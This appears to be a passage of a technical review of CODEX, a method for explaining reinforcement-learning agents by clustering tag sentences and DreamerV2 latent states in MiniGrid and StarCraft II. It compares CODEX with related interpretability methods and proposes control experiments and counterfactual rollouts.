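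Two of the lines conflict. One records marine 4299161601 moving closer to shard 4302569473 from step 24 to step 49, but the other records the shard being collected at step 28. Perhaps the tagging program kept measuring the distance to where the shard had been. Mathes and colleagues don't mention the conflict. Because the summariser only extracts existing lines, it can't invent one, but it also can't correct a wrong tag.

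### Groups appear when clusters can be smaller

The team reran episode 4 with min_cluster_size back at 10. This gave 23 clusters and about 30 summary lines, twice as many as before. One of the new clusters contained tags about groups, such as "Entities 4299161601, 4298899457 form group 1" and "Group 1 is dissolved". At the higher setting, HDBSCAN had treated these tags as noise.

The first summary left out something important, because whether two marines stay together or split up is one of the few strategic questions in a game about gathering scattered shards. Mathes and colleagues consider it a strength of CODEX that users can uncover rare tags by adjusting the settings, but a user who sees only the first summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Printing the 34 noise points below that summary would have revealed the groups without a second run.

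Even the longer summary describes the marines' behaviour poorly, because it includes the end of groups 2 and 3 but not their formation. The researchers also don't define a group. If the program counts two marines as a group whenever they come close enough, "form group 1" could mean only that they crossed paths on the way to different shards.

### Do the clusters capture time and identity?

Mathes and colleagues claim that the clusters retain information about time and about individual entities. As evidence, they point to two tags in different clusters:

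- "13 -- 14 Marine 4298899457 moves closer to shard 4303880193"
- "45 -- 48 Marine 4298899457 moves closer to shard 4303880193"

The team often found that two tags differing only in their step numbers were in different clusters, one tag from the first half of an episode and the other from the second. The summary therefore drew on both halves. The team saw similar splits between tags that differed only in an entity's ID.

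The observation is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the claim. People wrote the step numbers into the sentences, and different digits give a sentence a different vector. Without those numbers, the two tags above would be identical and have the same vector, so the embedding would not separate early from late. The clusters retain time only in that differences between the step numbers remain after MiniLM and UMAP process the sentences.

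It is still unclear whether MiniLM treats the numbers as quantities or as text. Steps 9 and 10 are consecutive but share no digits, while steps 14 and 41 have the same digits but are far apart in time. Entity numbers raise the same problem. Shard 4299423745 shares its first four digits with one of the marines, but only its first digit with shard 4304404481. If MiniLM treats the numbers as text, some clusters will reflect how the steps and entities happen to be numbered.

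Researchers could fairly easily test whether the clusters reflect the play or the entities' names. They could rename the entities, calling the marines "Anna" and "Boris" and giving each shard the name of a tree, then cluster the tags again. They could repeat this with the names assigned differently. The game would be the same each time, so clusters that reflect the play should barely change.

To test the effect of time, they could delete the step numbers or replace each with a random number, keeping the true steps in a separate column. If tags with similar false numbers end up together, the digits are driving the clusters. Adding 100 to every step would be a gentler check because it preserves the order of the steps and the gaps between them.

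The adjusted Rand index would be suitable for comparing the results. It measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. UMAP starts from a partly random layout, so the researchers would also need several runs on the unaltered tags to see how much the clusters change between runs. Mathes and colleagues report no test of this kind.

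For someone who only wants a summary that covers the whole episode, splitting the record into early and late parts and summarising each one is easier, and doesn't require a language model to recover the time from digits.

### What "moves closer to shard" explains

Suppose a marine at (0, 0) moves right to collect a shard at (3, 0), and another shard lies at (10, 1). The marine moves closer to both, so CODEX generates the same kind of tag for the target and for a shard the marine may never visit. It also generates a "moves farther from" tag for every shard on the left. None of these tags identifies the target, so if one becomes an exemplar, a reader could easily mistake the movement it describes for the marine's goal.

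An engineer would rather know whether the marines divide the map, whether each one goes for the nearest shard, and what happens when both head for the same one. Answering these questions requires comparing the shard a marine chose with the others it could have chosen, and no template does that.

The choice of game contributes to the problem. In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pocius, Neal and Fern argue that common test games such as Atari are of limited use for research on explanation because they mostly involve low-level control. Decisions come at very short intervals, and many of the games have no built-in high-level concepts for explaining them. They instead built StarCraft II minigames around strategic decisions. Gathering shards seems closer to the tasks they wanted to avoid.

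### Finding strategies across many episodes

In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) cluster whole episodes of StarCraft II combat, then search for logical formulas that describe each cluster. Their agent commands a small army that must destroy an enemy command centre. Impassable terrain may block any of the three lanes leading to it. On the way, the army can capture other buildings for reinforcements. The most valuable is the Starport, which provides aircraft called Banshees. They can fly over the terrain, and no enemy unit in this task can shoot them down.

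The team recorded 1,000 episodes from each of three agents: a trained reinforcement-learning agent, an agent that acts at random, and a hand-written expert that follows six rules in order of priority. Under one rule, if the army has any Banshees, only they attack the command centre.

A program first turns every step into 51 high-level features. Of these, 25 describe conditions, such as whether the Starport has defenders, and 26 describe actions, such as whether the ground units are advancing on it. Each episode then becomes one long vector. For the conditions, the vector holds a discounted count of how often each feature was true, with a discount of 0.99 per step. For the actions, it holds a number for every ordered pair of feature values $u$ and $v$:

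$$\psi_{uv} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda_{uv}|} \sum_{(l,m) \in \Lambda_{uv}} e^{-\kappa(m-l)}$$

Here $\Lambda_{uv}$ is the set of all cases where $u$ holds at step $l$ and $v$ at a later step $m$, and $\kappa$ is 1. If the army attacks at step 3 and retreats at step 5, that pair contributes $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. An episode where retreats quickly follow attacks therefore gets a different vector from one where they come much later.

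A clustering algorithm then merges the most similar episodes step by step. Sequeira and colleagues applied it to 900 episodes from the expert and 900 from the trained agent. They tried between two and ten clusters and kept the number with the best ratio of separation between clusters to spread within them, which was four for both.

To describe a cluster, the program fills in two templates from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when:

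- condition and action: at some point condition $C$ holds, and from the next step the agent does $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of the following $d$ steps
- action and goal: the agent does $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of the time until $G$ becomes true

The fraction $r$ allows for lapses. Without it, an agent that attacked 95 per cent of the time would fail the formula "always attacks". The program scores each formula by comparing $p$, the share of the cluster's episodes that satisfy it, with $q$, the share of the random agent's episodes that do. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, the score is

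$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A formula scores only 0.07 if it holds in 72 per cent of a cluster's episodes and 54 per cent of random play, but about 0.69 if it holds in every episode of the cluster and half of random play. Comparing clusters with random play guards against a weakness of CODEX, whose cluster scores would probably be just as high for an agent that had learned nothing.

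The results for the expert were mostly good. In one cluster, every episode satisfied a formula in which the army gets aircraft and then attacks the command centre with them for 60 steps, and almost no random episode did. In another formula for this cluster, the ground units stand still. Together, the two formulas closely match the expert's rule about Banshees.

Other formulas are much weaker descriptions. In one formula selected for the cluster where the expert often lost its whole army, the expert attacks Hellbats, a type of enemy reinforcement, when the two forces are evenly matched. Only 3 per cent of the cluster's episodes satisfy this formula. It still scores 0.53, because random agents almost never satisfy it and the score rises steeply as $q$ approaches zero. Sequeira and colleagues count it among the formulas that capture the expert's attention to relative strength. They also used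 the expert's policy to help choose the features, which must have made its rules easier to find.

The trained agent is a harder and more realistic case. It destroyed the command centre in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 52 per cent for the expert and 4 per cent for random play. Its four clusters had 535, 205, 158 and 2 episodes, the last of which was too small to interpret. In the cluster of 158, the agent followed something like the expert's plan, capturing the Starport and attacking with the Banshees.

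In the largest cluster, the army usually tried to capture a building and then wandered around the middle of the map. The team attributes the wandering to indecision, since a purposeful habit should have produced a formula. That inference depends heavily on the 51 features, none of which records which part of the map the army is in. If the agent had learned to wait in the middle, no formula could have expressed it directly.

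Still, these formulas come much closer to a strategy than CODEX's lines do. They link a condition to an action, or an action to a goal, and they cover hundreds of episodes. But they require a larger set of hand-designed features, and the team didn't test whether people understand the formulas.

### Condensing the play of a team

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, summarise the joint actions of four siege tanks, each controlled by its own agent. The method stores the tanks' actions and their times in a memory network that merges similar events and episodes. It then divides an episode into intervals, finds the typical actions in each, keeps those that at least two tanks performed, and merges repeats.

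In one winning episode of 254 steps, the tanks fight and then pass through eight points on the map. The summary reduces this episode to 26 rows. A typical row describes the tanks moving north from step 37 to step 48. The summary is easy to read, but it leaves out anything a tank does alone, such as drawing enemy fire.

The team showed people videos of five games in each of two scenarios, with and without explanations, and asked six questions about clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. They report 86.67 per cent agreement for a simple battle and 83.33 per cent for the longer task. These figures may not be shares of participants. Six questions about five games make 30 items, and the percentages would match 26 and 25 of those items passing the team's threshold. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

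*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a later, fuller version of the method, built from 1,000 episodes per scenario. Thirty-one people rated the explanations, and the median ratings were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. The summary of a short battle against four enemies has eight lines: the tanks back away, spread out, back away again, advance, and then fire together at enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn.

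The team then had the tanks follow this summary as a script. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, the scripted tanks won 93.2 per cent of battles, and the original agents won 93.7 per cent. Removing the line about spreading out cut the win rate to 19.8 per cent, while changing the directions the tanks spread in cut it only to 88.1 per cent. These results are much better evidence that a line matters than its place in a cluster is, and nobody could run CODEX's summary of episode 4 as a script.

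A winning script doesn't prove that the agents follow the same plan. Wai and colleagues list this scenario as having little randomness, so a fixed sequence of moves can win without reacting to anything. The trained agents choose each action from what they observe, and they might behave differently if the enemies started somewhere else. The summary contains no conditions, so readers can't tell from it what the agents would do in that case. The team suggests adding information about the game's state in future work.

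The order of events may also vary between episodes when each agent acts on its own information. Boggess, Kraus and Feng argue in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most existing methods assume central control and fail to handle this uncertainty. They aim to summarise the order of tasks and which agents cooperate on them. Such a summary could show whether two marines gathering shards divide the work the same way each time, which neither of CODEX's summaries of episode 4 shows.

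## Clustering the agent's latent states

CODEX also clusters latent states, which, unlike the tags, come from inside the agent's network. If these states change abruptly at a few moments in an episode, those moments might be turning points for the agent as well as for an observer.

CODEX runs the latent states of an episode through UMAP and HDBSCAN, as it does with the tags. A person then finds the step where one cluster ends and the next begins, and reads its tags to see what happened.

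Latent states are harder to cluster than sentences because there is only one per step and, unlike MiniGrid tags, they rarely repeat. Nobody writes templates for latent states, which removes one source of human influence but leaves the clusters without text to describe them. CODEX takes a typical member from each semantic cluster but looks at the edges of the latent clusters.

### Earlier maps of game-playing networks

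In 2015, well before CODEX, Mnih and colleagues presented the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned Atari games from pixels by estimating $Q$ for each action. They visualised its internal activity with t-SNE, which, like UMAP, places similar vectors close together on a plane.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, examined such maps in much more detail. They recorded the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, drew the map, and coloured it by facts such as the ball's position. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, three clusters covered the agent digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The agent stayed in these clusters until it finished the tunnel, then moved to clusters in which the ball bounced near or above the bricks. Another cluster came from a bug that lets the ball through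 an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did for a finished tunnel, and the team took this as a sign that the network encodes the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

Reading a map by hand is slow, and Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, built a simplified decision process from the clusters automatically. Each cluster becomes a single state, and a move from one cluster to another becomes a skill. The program counts how often the agent goes from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, which gives a probability $P_{ij}$, and prefers clusterings with low entropy:

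$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of points in cluster $i$. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster adds nothing to the total, while one that leads to two clusters equally often adds 0.69 for each of its points.

Standard clustering algorithms assume independent data, but the steps of a game depend on one another. The team therefore changed *k-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, to also take into account the steps just before and after. With a window of two, step 10 goes to the cluster whose centre is closest to steps 8 to 12 taken together. This is sensible for finding skills, but it builds continuity into the clusters, so their lasting for many steps is not evidence about the network.

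Zahavy and colleagues compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built from random clusters, and none of those scored better. This is a weak test, because random clusters separate steps that are close in time, and almost any grouping that keeps such steps together would score better. Random groups of consecutive steps would have been a much harder test.

Their "eject button" experiment is more convincing. They built the simplified process from 100 episodes and estimated its transitions separately for the best and worst of them. They then followed 60 new episodes and stopped any in which the agent's moves between clusters began to look more like those in the worst episodes than those in the best. The episodes they didn't stop had a higher average reward than the full set of 60, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. The agent's route through the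 clusters therefore predicts failure to some extent. But the clustering also used the network's value estimate for each state, and a falling estimate might have predicted failure without any clusters.

A gridworld example from the same work is closest to Door Key. An agent walks to a ball and back, and the two routes overlap. Clustering by position mixes the outward and return trips. The team fixed this by giving each square different coordinates after the agent reaches the ball:

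$$\phi(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x,y) & \text{before the ball} \\ (2L-x,\,y) & \text{after the ball} \end{cases}$$

In a maze of width $L = 5$, the square (2, 1) keeps its coordinates on the way out but is assigned (8, 1) on the way back, so the clusters match the two trips. People chose these coordinates. Latent clustering relies on the hope that a trained network makes such a separation itself, for instance by encoding the same square differently once the triangle has the key.

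### Three clusters in episode 8

Mathes and colleagues lowered min_cluster_size to 5 for the latent states of episode 8. HDBSCAN then placed all 24 states in three clusters. The first ends at step 5, when the player picks up the key, and the second ends at step 14, when the door is open. On the plane, the points follow the course of the episode in an arc from the bottom left to the top right.

The team describes this result as typical of MiniGrid and reports that they could work out from the map when the door opened and when the player took the key. They conclude that latent clustering identifies an episode's most crucial events. But they judged the match by eye and don't report how many of the 100 episodes have boundaries at these two events, how far off the boundaries are in the others, or how often a boundary falls where little happens.

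It is possible to estimate how surprising the match in episode 8 is. Suppose that the clusters are runs of consecutive steps, as the arc suggests, and that each has at least five steps. Giving five steps to each cluster uses up 15 of the 24 and leaves nine to share out among three clusters. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{9+2}{2} = 55$$

If all 55 splits are equally likely, somebody who named steps 5 and 14 beforehand would have a 1 in 55 chance of being right. A correct prediction would be fairly good evidence from a single episode.

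However, the team named the events after seeing the clusters, and other events could have looked just as meaningful, such as reaching the door, passing through it or turning towards the goal. With the key and the opening of the door, that makes five events and ten pairs, so up to 10 of the 55 splits would have looked like a success. If a boundary one step away from the event had also counted, 6 or 9 of the 55 splits would have matched the key and the door, depending on whether the step count starts at one or zero.

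The team already had the data to count exact matches across all 100 episodes, which would largely settle this. If every episode were like episode 8, chance alone would produce about two exact matches, so even 20 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

### Time and pictures

A count well above chance would show that the boundaries fall on the key and door events, but not that the agent treats these events as turning points. Two much simpler processes could also put the boundaries there.

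One is the passage of time, because each latent state includes DreamerV2's running memory, which carries over from one step to the next. Suppose an untrained network keeps 90 per cent of its memory at each step and adds random numbers. Once it has run for a while, the memories of adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.9, and those of steps ten apart have a correlation of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The nearest neighbours of each step are then usually the steps around it, so UMAP would tend to draw the episode as a trail, which HDBSCAN could cut wherever a gap happened to be wide. Mathes and colleagues present the arc in episode 8 as a picture of the episode's progress, but one would expect such an arc from almost any network with a memory.

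Drift explains why the clusters consist of consecutive steps, but not why they break at the key and the door. Changes in the image can explain those breaks. The key disappears from its square when the player takes it, and the door's drawing changes when it opens. DreamerV2's latent states primarily encode the image, so they register both changes even if neither affects what the agent does next. A turn of the triangle also changes the image, but only until the next turn. The key stays missing and the door stays open for the rest of the episode, and lasting changes like these would divide the episode into clusters.

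Drift and lasting visual changes together could therefore explain the whole result, even if the agent had learned nothing about keys and doors.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most informative comparison would be with an untrained network. Researchers could feed the images and actions of episode 8 into a DreamerV2 model with random weights and cluster its latent states in the same way. This network has a memory and receives the same images but has learned nothing. If its clusters also broke at steps 5 and 14, the original match would reveal very little about the trained agent. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes a similar lesson from earlier work on explaining networks: researchers should test whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, instead of judging whether it looks plausible.

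They could remove the effect of time by averaging the latent states at each step number over the 100 episodes and subtracting from each state the average for its step. If the triangle takes the key at different steps in different episodes, this removes most of the shared drift and leaves most of the change that comes with the key. They could also cluster the step numbers alone, or artificial trails that drift at the same speed as the real ones, and count how often the cluster boundaries fall on the same events.

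The images need a different control, such as changing the colour of the walls halfway through an episode without changing the task. A cluster boundary at that moment would indicate that the clusters reflect the image's appearance. A boundary at an event that matters to the task but barely changes the image would be stronger evidence that they reflect the task.

UMAP's layout is partly random, so repeated runs are important here too, especially because CODEX makes a new map for every episode from only a couple of dozen points. Positions on two maps are therefore not comparable, and a boundary might move from one run to the next. The team could repeat the mapping with other random seeds, and then train a second agent to see whether the same boundaries appear with a different network.

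With so few vectors, a map may not be necessary. Episode 8 has only 23 distances between consecutive latent states, and a program could calculate them directly in all 2,048 dimensions. If the key and the door divide the episode, the steps around them should stand out in a list of those distances.

### Why StarCraft II produced only noise

In StarCraft II, HDBSCAN labelled every latent state in every episode as noise. Mathes and colleagues suggest that clustering may have worked better in MiniGrid because they trained that model for longer and because the environment is simpler. They tested neither explanation, but propose studying how much training it takes before clusters appear. An easy way to start would be to save copies of the MiniGrid agent during training and cluster the latent states of each copy.

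HDBSCAN's default settings could also explain the noise labels. By default, the standard implementation doesn't accept a single cluster that contains the entire data set, so if it finds no split, it labels every point as noise. A smooth trail of latent states with no large gaps could therefore get the same label as randomly scattered points, even if the model had learned the game well.

The minimum cluster size, which the team doesn't report, may also have been too high. The tags of episode 4 end at step 49, so the episode has about 50 latent states. If the team kept the minimum of 20 that they used for the tags, two clusters would need at least 40 of those states.

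The StarCraft II game may not have any turning points. Door Key has clear stages, in which the agent gets the key, opens the door and then reaches the goal. The two marines gathering shards do much the same thing throughout, and each collected shard changes only a small part of the image. A plot of the StarCraft II latent states would help distinguish between the possible explanations. A smooth trail would suggest that the game has no stages or that the minimum cluster size was too high. A shapeless cloud would fit the team's suggestion that the model needed more training.

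### Clusters that form during training

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, build the clustering into the agent's training instead of applying it afterwards. They argue that the earlier Atari maps can't show whether states are grouped by the agent's understanding of the game or only by similar pixels, because each Atari game keeps the same scenes. They use four Procgen games, which keep generating new levels, so the same kind of situation can look very different.

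The agent learns with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A small extra network maps the features of each state to a point on a plane with eight movable markers, and each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest marker. The agent's policy then receives the cluster number along with the features. This is a major difference from CODEX, where the clusters don't influence the agent.

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three parts:

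$$L = L_{RL} + c\,(500\,L_{map} + L_{marker})$$

$L_{RL}$ is the ordinary PPO loss. The factor $c$ keeps the clustering weak while the agent still plays badly. It equals the agent's recent average score divided by 80 per cent of the game's highest score, capped at 1. For example, an agent that averages 4 in a game with a highest score of 10 gets a factor of 0.5.

$L_{map}$ keeps neighbours together on the plane. For every pair of states $i$ and $j$, the program turns the distance between their features into a similarity and then into a share of the total similarity:

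$$d(i,j) = \left(1 + \frac{\|f_i - f_j\|^2}{20}\right)^{-21/2} \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sum_{k \neq l} d(k,l)}$$

It calculates shares $q_{ij}$ from the points on the plane in the same way, and the loss is

$$L_{map} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij} \log q_{ij}$$

If two states are a distance of 1 apart and a third is a distance of 3 from both, the similarity is 0.60 for the close pair and 0.02 for each of the other two pairs. The close pair therefore has about 94 per cent of the total similarity. The map has a low loss if it reproduces each pair's share.

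$L_{marker}$ is the squared distance from each point to its nearest marker, and minimising it moves only the marker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2023) describes an earlier method in which training also pulled the features towards the cluster centres and used the clusters to predict the agent's most likely action. The newer method does neither, so that the clusters reflect distances the network has already learned.

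Even so, the newer method helps create the clusters it finds. The team acknowledges that joint training makes them denser. One likely reason is $L_{map}$, which is lower when a few close pairs hold most of the similarity. Counting each pair once, a perfect map of the three states above has a loss of 0.28, but the loss would be 1.10 if all three were equally far apart. Training can therefore reduce the loss by bunching the features together. The ordinary PPO agent, without the extra module, formed no clear clusters in the team's t-SNE map of CoinRun, which counts against their claim that such clustering arises naturally in reinforcement learning. CODEX's agents also had no such module.

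### What the eight clusters contain

Adding the module hardly affected the agents' scores, and the clusters are fairly easy to describe. In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges from left to right and scores by touching a mushroom at the far end. In one cluster, the agent walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. In another, it walks before jumping to a ledge at the same height or lower. In a third, it approaches the right-hand edge and the mushroom.

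The team hired 15 people to check such descriptions. Each watched clips from two of three games, sorted by cluster, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill, that the clips matched the given description, and that the skills helped them understand the environment and the agent's decisions. The average ratings were between 4.10 and 4.50. But the raters received the descriptions along with the clips, and nobody rated clips from shuffled clusters or from a simpler method, so it is hard to judge how much of the agreement comes from the clusters and how much from plausible descriptions.

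Looking at individual clusters led to more specific findings. In one Ninja episode, the agent went back and forth on a ledge for a long time with no mushroom in view, and its states stayed in the final-approach cluster throughout. The team concludes that the agent relies on the right-hand wall to start its final approach, and mistakes the wall for a sign that it has arrived. An engineer would want to find this kind of fault, and a list of positions and jumps would be unlikely to reveal it.

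They tested a similar suspicion in Jumper, where the agent finds a carrot with the help of a radar and a distance bar. Some states in the clusters for touching the carrot had no carrot in the image. When they removed the carrot from an image that had one, the state stayed in the same cluster. This is better evidence than a visual match because they changed one thing and observed the result. But they report the test for only one image, and the agent's next action could still depend on the carrot even if the cluster doesn't.

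### Stability and the untrained network

Zhang and colleagues also checked how much a map depends on the mapping method. They collected nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun and drew t-SNE maps of all of them, of half of them, and of the same half with another random seed. The arrangement of the points changed drastically each time, but in their own map the points stayed in place.

t-SNE's instability is a serious problem for anyone who reads meaning into the shape or position of its groups. The stability of the other map is less impressive, since a trained network always sends the same state to the same point. The more interesting question is whether a second agent, trained from scratch, would form the same eight clusters. The team trained agents with three seeds to compare scores, but doesn't report whether their clusters agree. They didn't test UMAP, so CODEX's maps may be more or less stable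 than the t-SNE ones.

The team also made the comparison with an untrained network that CODEX lacks. For 50,000 states from each network, they calculated how often the agent moved to a different cluster from one step to the next, and how far the images in a cluster were from the cluster's average image:

| Game | Cluster changes per step, trained | Cluster changes per step, untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Pixel distance, untrained |
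|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 10.8% | 28.3% | 100.0 | 77.1 |
| Jumper | 22.2% | 58.3% | 110.3 | 104.6 |
| Ninja | 26.8% | 27.1% | 141.5 | 87.6 |

Training made the images within a cluster less alike in all three games, most clearly in Ninja. This suggests that the trained network groups states by something other than visual similarity. Training also made the clusters last longer in Jumper and in FruitBot, where the average rose from about 3.5 steps to 9, but it made practically no difference in Ninja. The untrained network's clustering module was also untrained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning to play from that of learning to cluster. Training the module on a network with fixed random weights would separate them.

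Zhang and colleagues state that the method works poorly when a policy is far from optimal, because the features are then disordered. If the same is true of DreamerV2, this supports the idea that CODEX's StarCraft II model needed more training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of clusters matters a lot. They chose eight so that most clusters would have a single meaning, but some still have two. They have not yet tried the method with other learning algorithms or outside games.

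### Grouping states by where the policy leads

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) groups two states together if the policy is likely to lead from one to the other, without looking inside the network. Its method, SSX, draws a graph in which each state is a node and the step from $s$ to $s'$ has length $-\log f(s,s')$, where $f$ is the probability of that step under the policy. The shortest path between two states is then the most likely one. For example, a direct step with probability 0.5 has length 0.69, while a route of two steps, each with probability 0.8, has probability 0.64 and a total length of 0.45.

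SSX calculates coordinates for every state from these path lengths and then looks for the groups $\Phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\Phi} \sum_{s \in \Phi} \left[(s - c_\Phi)^2 - \eta\, C(s,\Phi)\right]$$

The first term keeps states close to the centre $c_\Phi$ of their group. In the second term, $C(s,\Phi)$ counts how many of the most likely paths out of the group pass through $s$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of this count. Within each group, the method then picks a few *strategic states* that lie on many of these outgoing paths but are far from one another. These states serve as intermediate goals in the explanation.

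In Four Rooms, an 11 by 11 grid with four connected rooms, the groups match the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states are the doors. Door Key has far too many states for a complete graph, so SSX uses only those within six moves of a chosen starting point. The strategic states correspond to looking for the key and getting it if the agent was trained with a locked door, and to looking for the door and getting through it if the door was unlocked.

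These are nearly the same events that CODEX found in episode 8, but the evidence differs. SSX shows where the policy tends to go, while latent clusters show which situations the network encodes similarly. A network could encode the key clearly and never act on it. SSX also includes states near the agent's path that the agent didn't visit, so it might distinguish an agent that seeks the key from one that has memorised a sequence of moves, which no clustering of a single episode can do.

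SSX has weaknesses too. It needs the probabilities of moving between states, which are hard to obtain in a game like StarCraft II, and the team chose the number of groups according to what people found understandable. Still, the team tested whether people could tell if a small Pacman agent was trying to eat food or hunt a ghost. Across 32 usable responses, people guessed more accurately from SSX than from a rule-based alternative.

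### From features to actions

More recently, researchers have studied which facts a network's internal state contains and whether the network uses them. The simplest tool is a *probe*, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes as a simple function trained to predict something understandable from a network's activations. For Door Key, researchers could train a probe to predict from the latent state whether the triangle has the key, using most of the 100 episodes for training and the rest for testing. This would use all the episodes and give a percentage accuracy instead of a judgement by eye.

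With *sparse autoencoders*, researchers don't have to choose in advance which facts to look for. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each number in a network's latent vector often mixes many quantities. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each vector as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to reconstruct the original from that list. Ideally, each number in the list represents one feature. A step in Door Key can belong to only one cluster, but separate features for holding the key and facing the door could both be active at that step.

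The features still need names, and it is easy to choose names that overstate what they represent. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) partly avoids this by scoring the features of robot policies against events that a program extracts from the robot's behaviour, independently of the autoencoder. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an agent that places shapes in buckets, and measures each feature's precision, which is how often a concept, such as a particular bucket, is present when the feature is active. A feature that is active in ten decisions, nine of which choose the same bucket, has a precision of 0.9 for that bucket. The training also requires the features to predict the agent's preferences among actions, which ties them to its decisions more closely than CODEX's latent clusters are.

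Being able to read a fact from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the fact, or that later layers may ignore it. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), for example, two world models for a block-pushing task both scored 0.90 out of 1 when a probe predicted the task's state from their latent states. But planning succeeded in 49 per cent of attempts with one model and 93 per cent with the other.

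The most direct test is to change the latent state and see whether the action changes. In Door Key, researchers could calculate the average change in the latent state from just before the triangle takes the key to just after, and add it to the state at step 3. If the agent then ignored the key and headed for the locked door, that would show that the difference between the clusters affects its choices. Any large enough change may disrupt the agent, so the test needs comparisons. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing such an edit with no edit, a random edit and one aimed at the wrong target.

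*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that editing an agent's memory can change its behaviour. The researchers used probes to find directions in the memory of a box-pushing agent, then added those directions to make it plan a longer route than necessary. The agent usually took the longer route, much more often than after edits based on random probes. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) found that similar edits to two world models for Breakout and Pong changed their predictions in related ways.

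For the Dreamer family, the evidence is less encouraging. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tried 11 ways of editing DreamerV3's internal state in Crafter, a survival game, and tested whether the edits changed its predictions as intended. Of the 33 confidence intervals, 32 include zero, and the other shows a slight change in the wrong direction. DreamerV3 is a later model, Crafter is much more complex than Door Key, and the tests measured the agent's predictions rather than its choice of action. Still, the results suggest that moving a Dreamer agent's latent state from one cluster to another may not be enough to change what the cluster appears to represent.

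## Showing what would have followed from a different action

Changing a Dreamer agent's action is easy, whereas editing its latent state may not change its predictions in the intended way. Mathes and colleagues call the world model's prediction of what follows the agent's chosen action a *factual*, and its prediction of what follows another action a *counterfactual*. They propose showing users summaries of both, but report no comparison or test of such summaries.

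Mathes and colleagues give one detailed example, which is imaginary. A robot has to fetch an apple as quickly as possible and takes the lift, although the stairs are shorter. The counterfactual for the stairs shows the robot starting slowly down, falling, and failing to right itself. They use the example to warn that a malicious user who saw this could send the robot down the stairs, but it also shows how an odd choice makes sense once the user sees what the robot expected from the alternative.

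### One branch in Door Key

In episode 8, the player picks up the key at step 5. Suppose a user asks what would have happened if it had turned left instead. A program could answer with the parts that CODEX already has:

1. Load the agent's latent state at step 5.
2. Replace "pick up" with "turn left", and have the world model predict the next latent state.
3. Let the agent's policy choose the next action from that predicted state, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
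4. Decode each predicted state into an image and write tags for it.
5. Do the same from the same starting state with the original action.
6. Summarise both branches and show the user how they differ.

After the left turn, a competent agent would probably turn back and take the key at step 7. If the rest of the route stayed the same, the door would open at step 16 instead of step 14. This result is unsurprising but useful, because an agent that had memorised a sequence of moves might continue the sequence and leave the key behind.

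The program should simulate the original action as well as the alternative, even though the user already has a record of what followed the original. If the model tends to draw the door one square too low, comparing its simulation of a left turn with the recorded game would make it look as if the turn had moved the door. When both branches come from the model, the same fault appears in both. The model also samples part of each predicted state at random, so the program should run each branch many times and report, for instance, in how many of 20 runs the door opened.

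CODEX's summaries could create false differences between branches. In 15-step branches from step 5, "The door is open" would occur about six times after the original action and about four times after the left turn. Both counts are too low to form a cluster of ten, so one summary might mention the open door and the other omit it, although the door opens in both branches. It would be safer to compare the full lists of tags and report those that appear in only one branch or at different steps.

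Even an accurate list of differences may not be the best thing to show. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, which focus on how it differs from an alternative. The complete explanations never did worse. This finding applies to explanations of a reasonable size. Two Door Key branches are short enough to show in full, but two StarCraft II branches with hundreds of tags each are not.

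### Choosing the step and the alternative

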